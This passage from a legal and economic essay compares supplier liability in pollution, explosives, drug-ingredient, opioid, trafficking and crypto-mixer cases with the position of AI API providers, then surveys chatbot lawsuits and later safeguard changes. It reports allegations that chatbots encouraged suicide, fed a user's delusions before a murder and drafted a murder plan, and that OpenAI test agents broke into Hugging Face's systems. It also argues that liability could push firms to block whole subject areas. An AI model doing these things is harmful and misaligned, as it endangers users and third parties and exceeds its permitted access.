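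A bond also has to be large enough to cover the cleanup. Texas set its bond amounts in the early 1990s, and they are far below the $20,000 to $40,000 it costs to plug a well (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*). As a well runs dry, its owner often sells it to a weaker company, which later sells it to one that can't afford to plug it. The chair of the state's oil and gas regulator told The Texas Tribune that orphan wells were appearing faster than the state was plugging them (*Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells*, 2025). *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the expected bill for these wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026. The bonds reduced the problem in 2002 but did not make drillers pay for all of it.

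Compulsory insurance might work similarly for start-ups that deploy AI models, if insurers can tell safe ones from dangerous ones. Texas insurers could consult years of drilling records, but insurers of toxic waste had a harder time. Alberini and Austin note that insurers told federal auditors in 1987 that Superfund's strict liability had made pollution cover harder to obtain.

### Suppliers whose expert customers cause harm

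All the companies in these pollution studies either ran the dangerous operation or owned the company that did. The studies show that firms respond to liability for risks they can control, but they are only indirect evidence about a supplier whose customer causes the harm. Such a supplier is also less likely to be liable. Hay and Spier note that courts have traditionally protected manufacturers when the product worked as designed or the customer hurt somebody on purpose.

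Chemical suppliers also benefit from the rules that protect companies selling in bulk to expert buyers. In *Higgins v. E.I. DuPont de Nemours & Co.*, Baltimore firefighters sued DuPont, claiming that its paint Imron had caused deaths and injuries among their children. They also sued Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide, which had sold DuPont an ingredient in bulk. In 1987 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the two suppliers didn't have to warn the firefighters, and an appeals court agreed. DuPont knew the chemical's dangers and packaged the paint, so it was much better placed to print a warning.

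A supplier can sensibly leave it to its customer to warn users if the customer can pay damages and will act on what it knows. This was true of DuPont but not of Vitek, the implant maker that went bankrupt. Many small companies that build on AI models are probably more like Vitek than DuPont. An API provider can often reach these companies' users directly by adding a warning to the model's answers, whereas Eastman Kodak had no similar way to reach the people who used DuPont's paint.

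### Fertiliser makers and the Oklahoma City bombing

Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a chemical manufacturer, ICI Explosives, for the harm the bombers caused. The bombers had used ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and mining companies use as an explosive. Explosive-grade pellets are more porous than fertiliser-grade ones, so they absorb fuel better. The victims alleged that ICI had sold explosive-grade pellets labelled as fertiliser, and that one of the bombers had bought 80 fifty-pound bags of them from a farm cooperative in Kansas.

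In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. Applying Oklahoma law, it held that the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen the bombing, because very few people could get the right materials, mix them correctly and set them off. The crime therefore broke the chain of causation. The product liability claim failed because the ammonium nitrate was no more dangerous than farmers, its ordinary buyers, would expect. Another federal appeals court ruled for fertiliser makers in 1999, after the owner of the World Trade Center sued them over the 1993 bombing there.

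The Oklahoma decision is hard to defend if the allegation about labels was true, as the court had to assume at that stage. Terrorists had used ammonium nitrate before, including in a 1970 bombing at the University of Wisconsin. Keeping explosive-grade pellets out of fertiliser bags would presumably have cost little. The dismissal removed one reason for manufacturers to take this precaution.

The case for making manufacturers pay for every bombing is much weaker. Suppose they sold 40 million bags a year and expected $20 million a year in damages from bombings. The price of a bag would rise by 50 cents, which farmers would pay. A terrorist who wanted 80 bags would pay an extra $40 and still buy them. Higher prices would therefore prevent almost no bombings, and liability would save lives only if it led to a safer product or better screening.

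A safer product was not readily available. The victims of both bombings argued that manufacturers could have used additives to make the fertiliser harder to detonate. But *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that nobody had yet found a practical way to do this for fertiliser in bulk. Screening was more promising, since a dealer can ask a stranger why he wants two tons of fertiliser. The manufacturer doesn't meet the buyer but could require its dealers to ask. Gun manufacturers likewise don't meet straw buyers but could require dealers to screen for them.

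An AI developer shouldn't rely too heavily on *Gaines-Tabb*. The court thought the bombing was unforeseeable largely because the bomb was difficult to build. A model that guides an unskilled person through the difficult steps removes that difficulty, and its developer may have tested for this danger before release.

### Waste contractors and careless distributors

Superfund holds companies responsible for some harm that other businesses do. A factory that hires a contractor to dispose of its hazardous waste can owe clean-up costs if the waste escapes, even if the factory was careful. When nobody can work out how much each company contributed, a court can make any one of them pay the whole bill. A solvent factory may then have to pay a bankrupt waste site's share, much as under Hay and Spier's residual liability. The factory therefore has a reason to generate less waste and to choose a careful,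 solvent contractor.

A company that sells a useful chemical is in a different position, even if it knows that its customer spills some. Shell sold pesticides to Brown & Bryant, a distributor in California that often spilled them while moving them between tanks. The distributor went out of business and left contaminated soil and groundwater. The state and federal governments tried to recover some of the clean-up costs from Shell, arguing that Shell had arranged for the disposal of the spilled pesticide.

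In *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for Shell, holding that a company "arranges" for disposal only if it intends some of the product to be thrown away. Knowing that a customer will spill some by accident isn't enough. But a factory can't avoid liability simply by calling its waste a product, because courts look at the purpose of the deal.

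Shell had tried to make its distributors more careful by giving them safety manuals and offering discounts to those that improved their equipment. Later it required them to have an engineer inspect their facilities. Brown & Bryant made several of the recommended improvements but remained careless. Shell's efforts helped its defence because they were evidence that it wanted fewer spills. The 1998 law on implant materials, by contrast, discourages suppliers from giving such help.

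The case doesn't show why Shell took these steps. It may have feared lawsuits, regulation or a bad reputation, or wanted its distributors to waste less pesticide. Its discount is still a useful example of an upstream firm paying its customers to be careful. An API provider could offer similar discounts to companies that let it inspect their safeguards.

### Shutting down suppliers of drug ingredients

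Governments can change a supplier's behaviour without waiting for a lawsuit, by licensing the supplier, making it check its customers or closing it. American officials have done all three to companies that sell ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are used in cold and asthma medicines and which criminals use to make methamphetamine.

A 1988 law required sellers of bulk ephedrine to keep records and identify their buyers, but it exempted most medicines in tablet form. Methamphetamine makers then switched to tablets. In 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that had together provided more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine in the United States. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects of the shutdown in *The War on Drugs* (2009), using national data on drug prices and California data on hospitals, treatment and arrests.

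The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 percent, and use of the drug among arrestees by 55 percent. Few studies of liability have found effects this large or this fast. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months. Evidently the closures did not deter other suppliers, or those suppliers did not notice who was buying. When the Milwaukee gun store stopped selling cheap handguns, its customers also turned to other dealers, but this only partly offset the benefit.

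Closing a supplier stops its sales at once but doesn't affect other suppliers, so it works best when they can't easily take its place. The prospect of damages can make every supplier more careful, but it does little if courts routinely find that the customer's crime broke the chain of causation. Cases also take years, and *Gaines-Tabb* ended more than three years after the bombing.

A rule that binds every seller partly avoids both problems. A 2006 federal law requires American shops to keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check each buyer's identity, record the sale and limit the amount. A buyer therefore gains less by going to another shop, although methamphetamine makers can still get ingredients from abroad. Because the law requires specific precautions and doesn't make shops liable for every crime committed with the drug, a careful shop has no reason to stop selling cold medicine.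 Opioid distributors also had a legal duty to watch for suspicious orders, which made it easier to sue and prosecute them.

Methamphetamine makers need a new supply of ephedrine for each batch, so losing a supplier interrupts production. Supply controls should therefore work better for hosted AI models, which criminals have to keep accessing, than for published weights, which they only have to download once.

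## Criminal liability and liability for assisting others' wrongs

Criminal law might make suppliers careful where damages don't, because executives must serve prison sentences themselves, while a company can add a fine to its prices and its insurer may pay a judgment. But prosecutors can seldom use criminal law against suppliers, because they usually have to prove that the supplier meant to help with the crime. When a 2018 law on sex trafficking made websites fear prosecution, some closed whole sections that lawful users also relied on. Opioid distributors agreed to much stricter screening of pharmacies only after states and cities had sued them for billions of dollars.

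### What counts as helping

Under the usual American rule, a supplier is guilty of aiding a customer's crime only if it did something to help and intended the crime to succeed. The rule for civil lawsuits is similar, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained it in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to an act of terrorism. The family alleged that the companies' algorithms recommended ISIS videos and that the companies did too little to remove them, despite knowing for years that ISIS was recruiting on their platforms.

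The Court unanimously rejected the claim. A plaintiff has to show that the customer committed a wrong, that the supplier was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and that it knowingly and substantially helped with the wrong itself. The family's allegations met the first two conditions but not the third. The family did not claim that the gunman had planned the attack on the platforms, or that the companies had treated ISIS differently from other users. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so a company that merely failed to act is liable only if there is strong evidence of a guilty mind. The Court reasoned that the companies would otherwise be liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

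The law firm Frost Brown Todd notes that the Court left room for claims against a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. A chatbot that answers the public's questions looks like a routine service. A developer that adapts a model for a customer it knows to be a fraudster would be much easier to prosecute. Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers failed at the Supreme Court in 2025 partly because Mexico had not identified particular lawbreaking dealers that the manufacturers were deliberately helping.

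The internet provider Cox knew more about its customers' wrongdoing than Twitter knew about its users'. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox over 163,000 notices identifying accounts used to share music illegally. Cox gave each subscriber 13 strikes. In those two years, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.

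In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Seven justices held that an internet provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, because it couldn't tell who in a household was sharing the music. But they objected that providers now face no realistic prospect of liability, no matter what they know or do about infringement. Before the ruling, providers had a reason to cut off repeat infringers, because federal law protected providers that had a reasonable policy of doing so.

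Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. A company that sells a video recorder never sees the buyer again, but a service provider can learn which customers are breaking the law and stop serving them. API providers can do the same. Mann (2026), in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine the decision playing a part in disputes over AI. The decision would help a developer accused of contributing to copyright infringement, but it doesn't protect one accused of negligence after somebody is hurt.

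### Officers who are guilty without intent

American food and drug law doesn't always require intent. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation and didn't do so is guilty of a minor offence, even without knowing about the violation. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president who had left a rat problem in a Baltimore warehouse to his subordinates. He was fined $250, but two executives of an egg company later received three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

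Since ignorance is no excuse, the doctrine gives executives a reason to look for violations. It did not reform Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 three Purdue executives pleaded guilty under the doctrine after the company had misled doctors about the drug's addictiveness. They received probation and paid $34.5 million between them. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to further crimes, committed in the decade after the executives' pleas. Prison sentences might have had more effect, but nobody can tell from one company. The doctrine applies only where a statute creates suitable duties, so it covers few decisions about AI models today.

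### Opioid distributors and makers

Opioid suppliers have far more specific duties than social networks do. Federal law requires distributors to detect suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones, and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Pharmacies must refuse to fill prescriptions they suspect customers will misuse. The DEA can suspend a supplier's licence, seek a fine or pursue criminal charges.

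Donahoe, in *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, studied 540 publicly reported cases from 2006 to 2014 in which prescribers (401), pharmacies or pharmacists (125), or distribution facilities (14) lost the ability to handle opioids. For every 100 pills that a closed pharmacy would have sold, the county's supply fell by 146, which suggests that other pharmacies became more cautious. For every 100 pills that a closed distributor would have supplied, local supply fell by only 38, because most pharmacies found another distributor. The pharmacies that looked most suspicious mostly couldn't find one, and they lost about 95 of every 100 pills the closed distributor would have sent them.

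Donahoe estimates that the closures prevented 5,948 deaths from drug poisoning, about 11 for each supplier closed. He found no increase in heroin deaths, although his estimates can't rule out an increase of up to about half the fall in prescription opioid deaths. Other studies of the closures found less encouraging reactions from other suppliers and users.

| Supplier closed | What happened to supply | Study |
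|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Fell in the county by 146% of the pharmacy's sales | Donahoe |
| Pharmacy | Fell by 5% within five miles, but nearby rivals sold about 1% more | Gui and colleagues |
| Pharmacy | Changed little within 100 miles | Soliman |
| Distributor | Fell in the county by 38% of the distributor's sales | Donahoe |
| Doctor | Fell by 10% in the county | Soliman |

Gui, Qin and Xiao (2025), in *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion*, also used a model of users' choices to predict the effect of closing the ten worst pharmacies in every county, if the DEA did so. Opioids reaching non-medical users would fall by more than a quarter, but the black market would make up for over a third of the decline in non-medical use through pharmacies. In *Disrupting drug markets*, Soliman found that some users switched to heroin after a crackdown on a doctor, yet overdose deaths fell overall. Closing rogue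 suppliers therefore seems to save lives, but it is less certain that it deters the remaining suppliers by frightening them into taking more care. Donahoe's data also combine arrests with lost licences, so we can't tell from them what the threat of prison adds.

Enforcement in Mingo County, West Virginia, sharply reduced opioid shipments, but it came late. Between 2006 and 2014, distributors shipped more than 43 million opioid pills to the county, about 1,600 for each of its 26,839 residents. In 2009 and 2010 the DEA raided two clinics and a pharmacy, and courts sent four doctors to prison for between six months and a year. Shipments to the county fell by 73 percent, and they fell even at a pharmacy that stayed open after agents raided its owner's other shop. Three distributors had supplied most of the drugs to the county's busiest pharmacies, and only one of the three had ever reported those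 pharmacies to the DEA.

Few suppliers faced anything like this. There were 125 pharmacy cases, while more than 84,000 pharmacies sold opioids, and the 540 closures together reduced the national supply by only 4 percent. When distributors failed to report suspicious shipments, the DEA usually let them settle for civil penalties and stay in business, according to Route Fifty's *Shouldn’t There be a Law Against Reckless Opioid Sales* (2019). PBS's *Drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders gets license revoked* (2023) reports that the distributor Morris & Dickson kept its licence until 2023, after a delay of several years.

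McKesson, one of the three largest drug distributors, paid $13 million in 2008 and promised to monitor orders better. Over the next five years it filled 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado and reported 16 as suspicious. In 2017 it paid another $150 million, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. Penalties this small were easy to treat as a business expense. The distributors and other companies also lobbied successfully for a law that made it harder for the DEA to suspend them, Donahoe reports.

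Some executives eventually went to prison. Insys had bribed doctors to prescribe its fentanyl spray, and its founder received a sentence of five and a half years in 2020. In 2019, Rochester Drug Cooperative became the first distributor to face federal criminal charges over opioids, and its former chief executive later received 27 months. Both cases came years after the peak in prescriptions, so they can't have done much to limit it.

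The biggest change in screening came from civil lawsuits. In a settlement that took effect in 2022, the three largest drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. They also agreed to stop suspicious orders, keep their sales staff out of those decisions, and send their data to an independent clearinghouse that can see a pharmacy's orders from all three. Johnson & Johnson, which had already left the opioid business, promised to stay out. Pharmacists soon complained that undisclosed limits on their orders were keeping legitimate patients from getting painkillers and other controlled medicines. Opioid prescriptions had already been falling for a decade, so it is hard to say how many more the settlement prevented.

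### Websites and the 2018 trafficking law

The Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. It also removed part of the protection that Section 230 gives websites against lawsuits and state prosecutions over their users' posts. President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018.

Craigslist had closed its personal ads in March, as soon as Congress passed the bill, saying that it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. DuPont had reasoned similarly about medical implants. Most personal ads were lawful, but they were free to post, so Craigslist gave up almost no revenue by removing them. EFF, a digital rights group that opposed FOSTA, reports that other platforms censored users or shut down, and that sex workers lost shared lists of violent clients, which were a safety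 precaution. Not every change was due to the law, however. The crowdfunding site Patreon had already tightened its rules on pornography in October 2017, according to Truthout's *Anti-Trafficking Laws Are Hurting, Not Helping, but Sex Workers Are Fighting Back*.

Federal agents seized Backpage, the leading site for sex advertisements, five days before the president signed FOSTA. They relied on older criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked, so FOSTA didn't cause the closure. Because the seizure and the signing were so close together, researchers can't easily use surveys to separate their effects.

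In a survey by Blunt and Wolf, of the sex worker-led group Hacking//Hustling, 21 percent of online respondents said they could no longer reach safety resources they had used before, according to The Daily Dot. According to a trade-press headline on the study, one in three faced more violence (French, in *Study*). Jones (2022), in the peer-reviewed article *FOSTA*, also concludes that the law made sex work more dangerous, including outside the United States. These reports agree, but the surveys rely on volunteers. COYOTE RI (2022), for instance, recruited respondents through social media and by contacting escorts who advertised online, which would miss most people who had left the internet and probably most of those under a trafficker's control.

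Scott Cunningham and two other economists studied cities where Craigslist opened an "erotic services" section between 2002 and 2010. The Lily reports that the female homicide rate fell by 10 to 17 percent after the section opened. If online advertising made women safer, closing sites probably made some of them less safe. But the estimate seems too large to reflect sex workers alone, who are thought to make up only a few percent of murdered women in the United States. The data also predate FOSTA, so they can't show what happened when the sites closed.

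None of these studies shows whether FOSTA reduced trafficking, which was its purpose. By March 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new offence in only one known case. Much of the advertising had moved to sites hosted abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence.

### Developers of cryptocurrency mixers

A cryptocurrency mixer combines many people's coins so that outsiders can't trace a payment to its source. Some people use mixers for privacy and others to launder stolen money. The operator of an older mixer, Bitcoin Fog, took custody of his users' coins, and a federal appeals court has upheld his conviction (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet were harder cases because they were open-source programs whose users kept control of their own coins.

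American prosecutors charged the Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions against North Korea, and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of the licensing charge, which required proof that he knew the business was moving criminal money. The jury could not agree on the other two charges. Samourai's founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, pleaded guilty to a similar licensing charge and received sentences of five and four years that November. A Dutch court had already sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years for money laundering.

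The developers had done more than publish code. Samourai ran the server that coordinated its users' transactions and charged fees for mixing, and its founders had promoted the service to criminals. Storm and his partners maintained the website through which most people used Tornado Cash. These cases therefore don't establish that programmers are guilty whenever a criminal uses software they published.

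Other developers nevertheless reacted within weeks of the Samourai arrests in April 2024. The company behind Wasabi Wallet blocked American users and then shut down its mixing service for everyone. The French maker of Phoenix, a bitcoin wallet that wasn't a mixer, removed it from American app stores. Phoenix returned a year later, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers and wallets for what their users did. Volunteers soon ran replacements for Wasabi's service, much as other suppliers replaced sellers of methamphetamine ingredients that had been shut down.

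A few developers added safeguards. Privacy Pools, launched in 2025, lets users show, without revealing which deposit was theirs, that their coins didn't come from known thefts. Tornado Cash had begun blocking sanctioned addresses on its website in 2022, before the arrests, but criminals could avoid the block by using the underlying program directly. These examples suggest that withdrawal was the more common response, though nobody seems to have counted how many developers changed their products, quit or moved abroad.

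### Whether prison deters better than damages

The threat of prison should matter most when a company is judgment-proof, because a court can imprison its managers even if the company can't pay damages. In the survey of law students discussed earlier, a possible criminal fine discouraged risky behaviour much more than a possible lawsuit did.

But how well the threat deters depends heavily on how likely punishment is. Suppose a sales manager would give up $3 million to avoid a three-year sentence. If one in every thousand managers who fill suspicious orders goes to prison, the expected cost is $3,000, and a $20,000 bonus outweighs it. At one in fifty, the expected cost is $60,000, and the manager is better off refusing the orders.

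Companies can also offset part of the threat of prison, despite the claim that they can't, by paying managers more to accept the risk or hiring people who worry less about it. Donahoe's model similarly predicts that the most dangerous customers gather at the pharmacies that fear enforcement least. A rare prosecution is least likely to deter these pharmacies.

Clemency lowers the expected punishment further. In December 2026 President Trump pardoned a former casino president who had admitted letting an illegal bookmaker gamble millions of dollars (The Nevada Independent, *Trump pardons ex-casino leader who pleaded guilty to not disclosing suspicious transactions*, 2026). *How “Bitcoin Jesus” Avoided Prison* (Asher-Schapiro and Redden, 2026) describes a wider decline in the prosecution of white-collar crime under his administration.

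Rare enforcement barely changed how the large opioid distributors behaved, yet a law that prosecutors hardly used led Craigslist to close its personal ads immediately. One explanation is that complying would have cost the distributors more, since they made money on every order they filled, while Craigslist earned almost nothing from the ads. The distributors' lapses also usually led to a fine for the company rather than prison for anyone. Executives who risk prison have little reason to weigh the benefits to harmless users, because they receive hardly any of those benefits themselves. Criminal liability with a vague boundary is therefore especially likely to make companies withdraw services. An AI company facing such a law might well block all questions about chemistry or medicine rather than pay for a better way to recognise dangerous ones.

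### The incentive to avoid knowledge

Any rule that punishes a supplier for what it knows gives the supplier a reason not to find out. Courts limit this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. As Ochoa explains, the Supreme Court held in a 2011 patent case that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believed there was a high probability of wrongdoing and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness isn't enough. A company that destroys a worrying report could therefore be found wilfully blind, but one that never set up a monitoring system may well not be.

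A Senate investigation found in 2017 that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that a child was for sale, and then published them. The editing hid evidence of the crime from the police without protecting the child. It also helped show that the company knew what it was selling, so the tactic can backfire once investigators obtain internal records.

*Cox* largely removes the incentive to avoid learning about infringement in copyright cases, since an internet provider can now know about it without becoming liable. But it also removes the legal pressure to act on that knowledge. The duties on opioid distributors work better in principle, because a distributor breaks the law by failing to look for suspicious orders and so can't protect itself by staying ignorant.

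Even a duty to monitor covers only what the supplier can see. Research by Indiana University's business school, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), found that some pharmacies escaped the DEA's attention by buying from dozens of distributors. Each distributor saw only part of a pharmacy's total. The clearinghouse in the 2022 settlement addresses this by combining order data from the three largest distributors. Someone who splits a dangerous project among several AI providers can hide it the same way, because each provider's logs contain only a few harmless-looking requests.

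## API providers: lawsuits and changes in safeguards

Since 2024, families and governments have sued chatbot companies over suicides, a murder, a school shooting and fake sexual images. The companies have added parental controls, restricted teenagers and loosened their criteria for reporting users to the police, often within weeks of a lawsuit. But news reports, investigations and bills arrived at about the same time, so it's unclear from the dates how much the lawsuits contributed. Nearly all the cases also concern chatbots that the developer itself offers to the public, so they are weak evidence about a provider whose business customers cause the harm.

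### Harm to the user

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* comes closest of any AI case to testing an upstream supplier's liability, because she also sued Google. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Character.AI's two founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting the company, and that Google later rehired them.

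Garcia argued that Google had supplied the app's underlying language model and helped build it into the finished product. If so, Google would lose the usual protection for component suppliers. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let this claim proceed, along with a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. An ordinary API provider that only answers a customer's requests would be harder to sue on either ground.

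Lawyers disagree about whether the judge also decided that Character.AI's chatbot is a product. One summary is titled *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and she was deciding only whether the case could continue.

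In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia, and the court dismissed her lawsuit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The companies also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents don't disclose the terms (Newser's *Google to Settle Suit Alleging Chatbot Pushed Teen to Suicide*), so other suppliers can't tell whether Google paid anything.

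In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is ongoing, the parents of Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide in April 2025, when he was 16. They sued on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is one of California's two tests for a defective design (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)). They also say OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If so, the precaution would have cost little to develop, which helps a negligence claim.

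In January 2026 a San Francisco judge combined Raine with similar cases for pretrial proceedings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts 12. The cases concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time (Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*). By August the court had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In November the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

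Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and others that its products were safe when they weren't. The states cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data.

A company accused of false advertising can make its product as safe as it claimed, or it can claim less. Claiming less is cheaper. Gun manufacturers, for example, could respond to Remington's settlement by changing their advertisements. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, see a similar problem with AI companies' public warnings about their own technology. Lawyers suing a company can use such warnings to prove that it foresaw the harm, so VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for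 less candour. If they are right, lawsuits could leave customers with less information about which AI models are safe, and in economic models of manufacturers, customers who can't judge safety won't pay for it.

### Harm to other people

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions that she was spying on him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. The Adams case joined the coordinated proceedings in state court.

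OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case, arguing that it duplicated the first. Seeborg refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT's design led to Adams's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it led to Soelberg's suicide (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He didn't rule on whether OpenAI was at fault in either death.

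The precaution is much the same in both cases, since a model that stopped confirming paranoid beliefs would protect both the user and his mother. But OpenAI can also argue against the mother's estate that her son's crime broke the chain of causation. If courts accept that, OpenAI would pay for only some of the harm from the flaw, and the expected damages would understate the value of fixing it. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

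The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits concern what a provider must do once its monitoring has found a dangerous user. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but decided the danger was not credible and imminent enough to tell the police. She opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother, her brother and six people at a school, then herself.

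Survivors, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. Around the start of September, after mediation failed, witnesses added 30 cases to the many already filed (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The choice of court also affects deterrence, because British Columbia's wrongful-death law mainly compensates relatives for lost financial support and so awards little for the death of a child.

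On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret, allowing only narrow redactions of material such as advice on weapons (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). Four days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the police when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It added that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards worked, but they were also repeated signs that something was wrong with the user.

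A duty to report could lead a provider to report too many users. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning an attack. A very good detection system flags 45 of the 50 and only one in every 100,000 of the rest. That makes about 5,000 false alarms, or 111 for every real one. If the provider must pay when it misses an attacker but not when it sends the police to an innocent person's home, it has a reason to report everyone the system flags. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, and a negligence rule could require a sensible review without making the provider pay for every mistake.

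The victims of sexualised images had no part in the conversations. In late 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women and some children so that they appeared nearly naked. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January. xAI sued her in Texas, saying that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. Because xAI's own computers produced each image, the company could have blocked the harmful act itself, whereas a gun manufacturer can only make such an act harder.

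Some of the newest AI lawsuits concern harm that no downstream user caused. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach in September, seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it develops AI (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The case is about OpenAI's responsibility for its own operations, so a victory for the group wouldn't make OpenAI liable for what its customers do.

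### What the companies changed, and when

The table lists the main changes to hosted chatbots and the pressure the companies faced. It includes Meta for comparison, because the pressure on Meta began with a news report rather than a death that led to a lawsuit.

| Date | Change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds links to a suicide helpline and new limits for minors | Garcia sues the same week |
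| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued days earlier |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans for better blocking and easier access to emergency services | Adam Raine's parents sue the same day |
| 29 August 2025 | Meta says its chatbots will avoid romantic talk and self-harm with teenagers | Reuters had published Meta's lax internal rules two weeks earlier, and a senator had opened an investigation |
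| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Raine lawsuit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More lawsuits, the federal inquiry and a Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors |
| 9 and 14 January 2026 | xAI limits Grok's image tool on X to paying users, then blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothes | Worldwide press criticism and several official investigations; St. Clair sues on 15 January |
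| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages in ChatGPT | Lawsuits by several families |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A court had combined the GPT-4o lawsuits two weeks earlier |
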